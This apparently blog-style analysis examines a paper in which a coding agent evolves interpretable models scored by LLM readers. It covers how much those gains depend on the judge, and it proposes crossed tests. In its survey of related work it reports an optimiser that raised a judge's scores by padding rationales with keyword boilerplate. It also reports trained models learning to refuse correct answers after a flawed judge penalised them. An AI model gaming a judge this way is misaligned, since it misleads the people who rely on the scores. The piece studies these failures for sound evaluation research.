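The table shows the share of held-out tests that each reader passed. If the caption is right, scores from different parts of the paper are comparable.

| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
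| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.49 | About 0 |
| TabPFN (a neural network for tables) | 0.17 | About 0 |

HingeEBM is slightly more readable than linear regression when GPT-4o is the reader, but 19 points less readable when GPT-5.4 is. The correlation is high despite this reversal because simple equations are far more readable than black-box models for both readers.

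HingeEBM still predicts much better than linear regression, so the paper can fairly claim that no existing model matches HingeEBM's combination of accuracy and readability. But with GPT-5.4, the gain in accuracy comes with a loss of readability that GPT-4o's scores don't show.

Singh and colleagues attribute many of the drops to GPT-5.4 declining to answer when a summary lacks the necessary information. GPT-4o often guessed and was sometimes right by chance. Some of the readability measured with GPT-4o therefore reflected lucky guesses, which the loop could not distinguish from answers based on the summary.

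Haiku's leniency is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the code for the evolved models in this run, so Haiku may find their summaries easier because they come from its own family. The researchers also reworded the prompt for Haiku, but that may matter less, because *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) found fairly steady results across prompts when a language model only had to carry out an explanation's instructions. Comparing scores on the existing baselines could separate family advantage from general leniency. If Haiku's scores were 10 points higher than GPT-4o's for evolved models and 4 points higher for baselines, a family advantage could account for at most 6 of the 10 points.

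The layout of a text can also affect readers differently. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports how often models changed their decisions when a table row was rewritten as sentences. Llama-3.3-70B changed 19.0% of its decisions, compared with 0.4% when the original request was repeated. GPT-6 Luna changed 17.5%, but it also changed 13.3% when the original request was repeated, so much of its apparent sensitivity to layout was noise.

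### A different reader in the loop

Rescoring finished models can't show what the coding agent would have built for another reader, so the researchers ran the loop once more with GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-4o. This run favoured regularised linear models, compact trees, and models that choose a method for each dataset, whereas the GPT-4o runs had favoured sums of bent lines and small steps.

This is only one run, and repeated runs with GPT-4o also varied widely. But the direction of the result makes sense, because a reader that does not guess gives no credit for a summary that leaves out necessary information. This gives simple models that can print everything an advantage.

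The improvement was also small. With the stricter reader, the best evolved model passed 73% of the held-out tests and linear regression passed 69%, a difference of about six tests. The two had the same prediction rank. Some of the evolved model's lead is probably luck, since it was the highest scorer among 87 candidates.

### Optimisation against a judge in other studies

Other studies have measured how much of an improvement remains when a different judge scores it. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved the prompts that four models used to answer Swiss law exam questions. They used feedback from either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a strict one, and then had both judges score the results. The table shows the average gains across the four models on a 0–100 scale.

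| Judge used to improve the prompts | Gain according to Qwen | Gain according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The researchers conclude that strict feedback leads to prompts that overfit the judge. Their examples support this, as some of these prompts contain advice about one particular exam case. But the averages show little sign that either judge favoured its own prompts. Both judges scored the Qwen-tuned prompts higher, Qwen by 2.7 points and DeepSeek by 2.4. Qwen's leniency may explain why its feedback produced better prompts, but with only one lenient judge and one strict judge, any other difference between them could also explain it.

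Two other studies found that gains held under a different judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rescored an improvement on 12 held-out tasks, giving a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the judge family used in the optimisation. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), models trained with GPT-5.4 as the judge kept their ranking under two other judges, although their absolute scores changed.

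An optimiser can also exploit flaws in how a judge scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave heavy weight to certain keywords when it scored rationales. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every rationale began with boilerplate full of those words, which raised the score without adding meaning. The team had also tuned the judge on 15 examples. It matched human labels on 80% of those, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

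Using a panel inside the loop doesn't remove errors that its members share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a language-model judge supplying the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the Llama model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same damage, with losses of 85% and 95% in the two models tested, because the judges doubted the same answers.

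The judges' preferences about form carried over to new questions, but their mistakes about single answers hardly did. In all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model also gave long answers to new questions. The comparison with a coding agent is loose, because Yue and Vance changed the weights of language models, whereas a coding agent edits a program. Still, layout is part of a summary's form, and a layout habit that suits the reader in the loop will appear in every summary the program prints.

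### Four agents on a data-analysis benchmark

The practical test of the evolved models was *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs datasets with research questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Eleven experts analysed the data independently, and their approved decisions form the standard.

Singh and colleagues collected ten evolved models into a package and gave it to four agents with a usage guide. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and rated its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. The table shows the averages over 13 datasets.

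| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved package | Gain in points | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 3.16 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 1.99 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 0.64 | 7.9% |

Gains in points are a better guide than percentage gains, because percentages have no clear meaning on a scale that starts at 1. The paper reports that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but its appendix shows Copilot with Sonnet dropping from 7.9 to 7.7 on one of them.

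Two controls tested whether the agents did better merely because the prompt drew their attention to a package. They used the same wording to recommend an existing package, imodels in one and interpretML in the other. The scores of the two Copilot agents changed by between −2.4% and +3.4%, and Codex improved by 2.7% and 2.8%. Attention alone therefore can't explain the large gains. For Codex, it could account for about a third of the improvement, leaving about 0.4 points for the evolved models. These controls don't show how much the guide contributed, but testing the standard tools with an equally helpful guide would.

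GPT-4o was the only judge, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports scores from another. It was also the reader used to shape the package, so the judge overlapped with the optimiser's target. The comparison cancels out GPT-4o's bias toward an agent's general style, but not a bias toward what the package adds. The package's summaries list a signed coefficient for each variable, and GPT-4o may rate analyses that repeat such lists as clearer or more complete. On a mortgage dataset, these coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6. That could be a real improvement, since the agent reported an effect it would otherwise have missed.

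The error bars also overstate the precision of the scores, because they treat three ratings of each of three analyses as nine separate evaluations.

The study therefore supports some claims better than others:

- Summaries shaped by GPT-4o are readable to other models, including one from another family. This rests on questions with known answers.
- Agents built on Gemini, Claude and GPT models all produced analyses that GPT-4o rated higher. The gains of two to three points are large enough that a modest bias in the judge would not erase them.
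- The exact size of every gain, and whether Codex benefited at all beyond the effect of a recommended package, depends on GPT-4o.

The paper also reports a strong correlation between held-out interpretability scores and performance on downstream tasks, but gives no figure for it. The benchmark tested the ten models as one package, so it can't show whether the more readable ones helped more. Evidence from other tools is a reason for caution. *AuditBench* (2026) gave agents tools for finding hidden behaviours in language models and found that even useful tools didn't always help them. One tool went unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal activity, haven't clearly helped agents either.

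### A crossed test

The cheapest next step is to have new judges rate the existing analyses. The four agents produced 624 analyses across four conditions, 13 datasets and three runs, and GPT-4o gave them 1,872 ratings. One rating per analysis from each of two new judges would require 1,248 more ratings. At least one judge should come from a model family that supplied none of the agents, such as Qwen or Mistral, and neither judge should see the names of the packages or models.

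The benchmark's original scoring offers a further check, in which Gu and colleagues compare individual decisions in an analysis, such as the choice of variables, with those the experts approved. For changes to the data, a program can check whether two pieces of code produce the same column. GPT-4o does some of the matching, but it judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing, not how good the analysis is. Experts could also rate a random sample of the analyses without knowing which tools the agent had used.

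New judges can't show whether the package suits some readers better than others because of the reader in the loop. For that, the researcher has to evolve several packages, each with a reader from a different family, and give every package to agents from every family. The coding agent should stay the same, and each reader needs several runs because the runs vary so much. Suppose the gains over standard tools, averaged over all judges, are as follows:

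| Reader in the loop | Gain for a GPT agent | Gain for a Claude agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The Claude agent gains more from either package, perhaps because it had more room to improve. To remove such differences, the researcher adds the two same-family gains, subtracts the two cross-family gains, and halves the result: (2.0 + 2.8 − 2.4 − 1.2)/2 = 0.6 points. This is the average benefit of a package shaped by a reader from the agent's own family. If it is close to zero, developers can use whichever reader is cheapest. If it is large, they should evolve a package for each family, or use readers from several families in the loop and choose models by their lowest score across those readers.

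The researcher should keep one more language-model family out of the loop and have its agents use the finished packages. Their gains would estimate what a user of some other language model could expect. Before the loop starts, a program should compare each printed equation with its model's predictions, and the researcher should drop any model whose summary doesn't match them.
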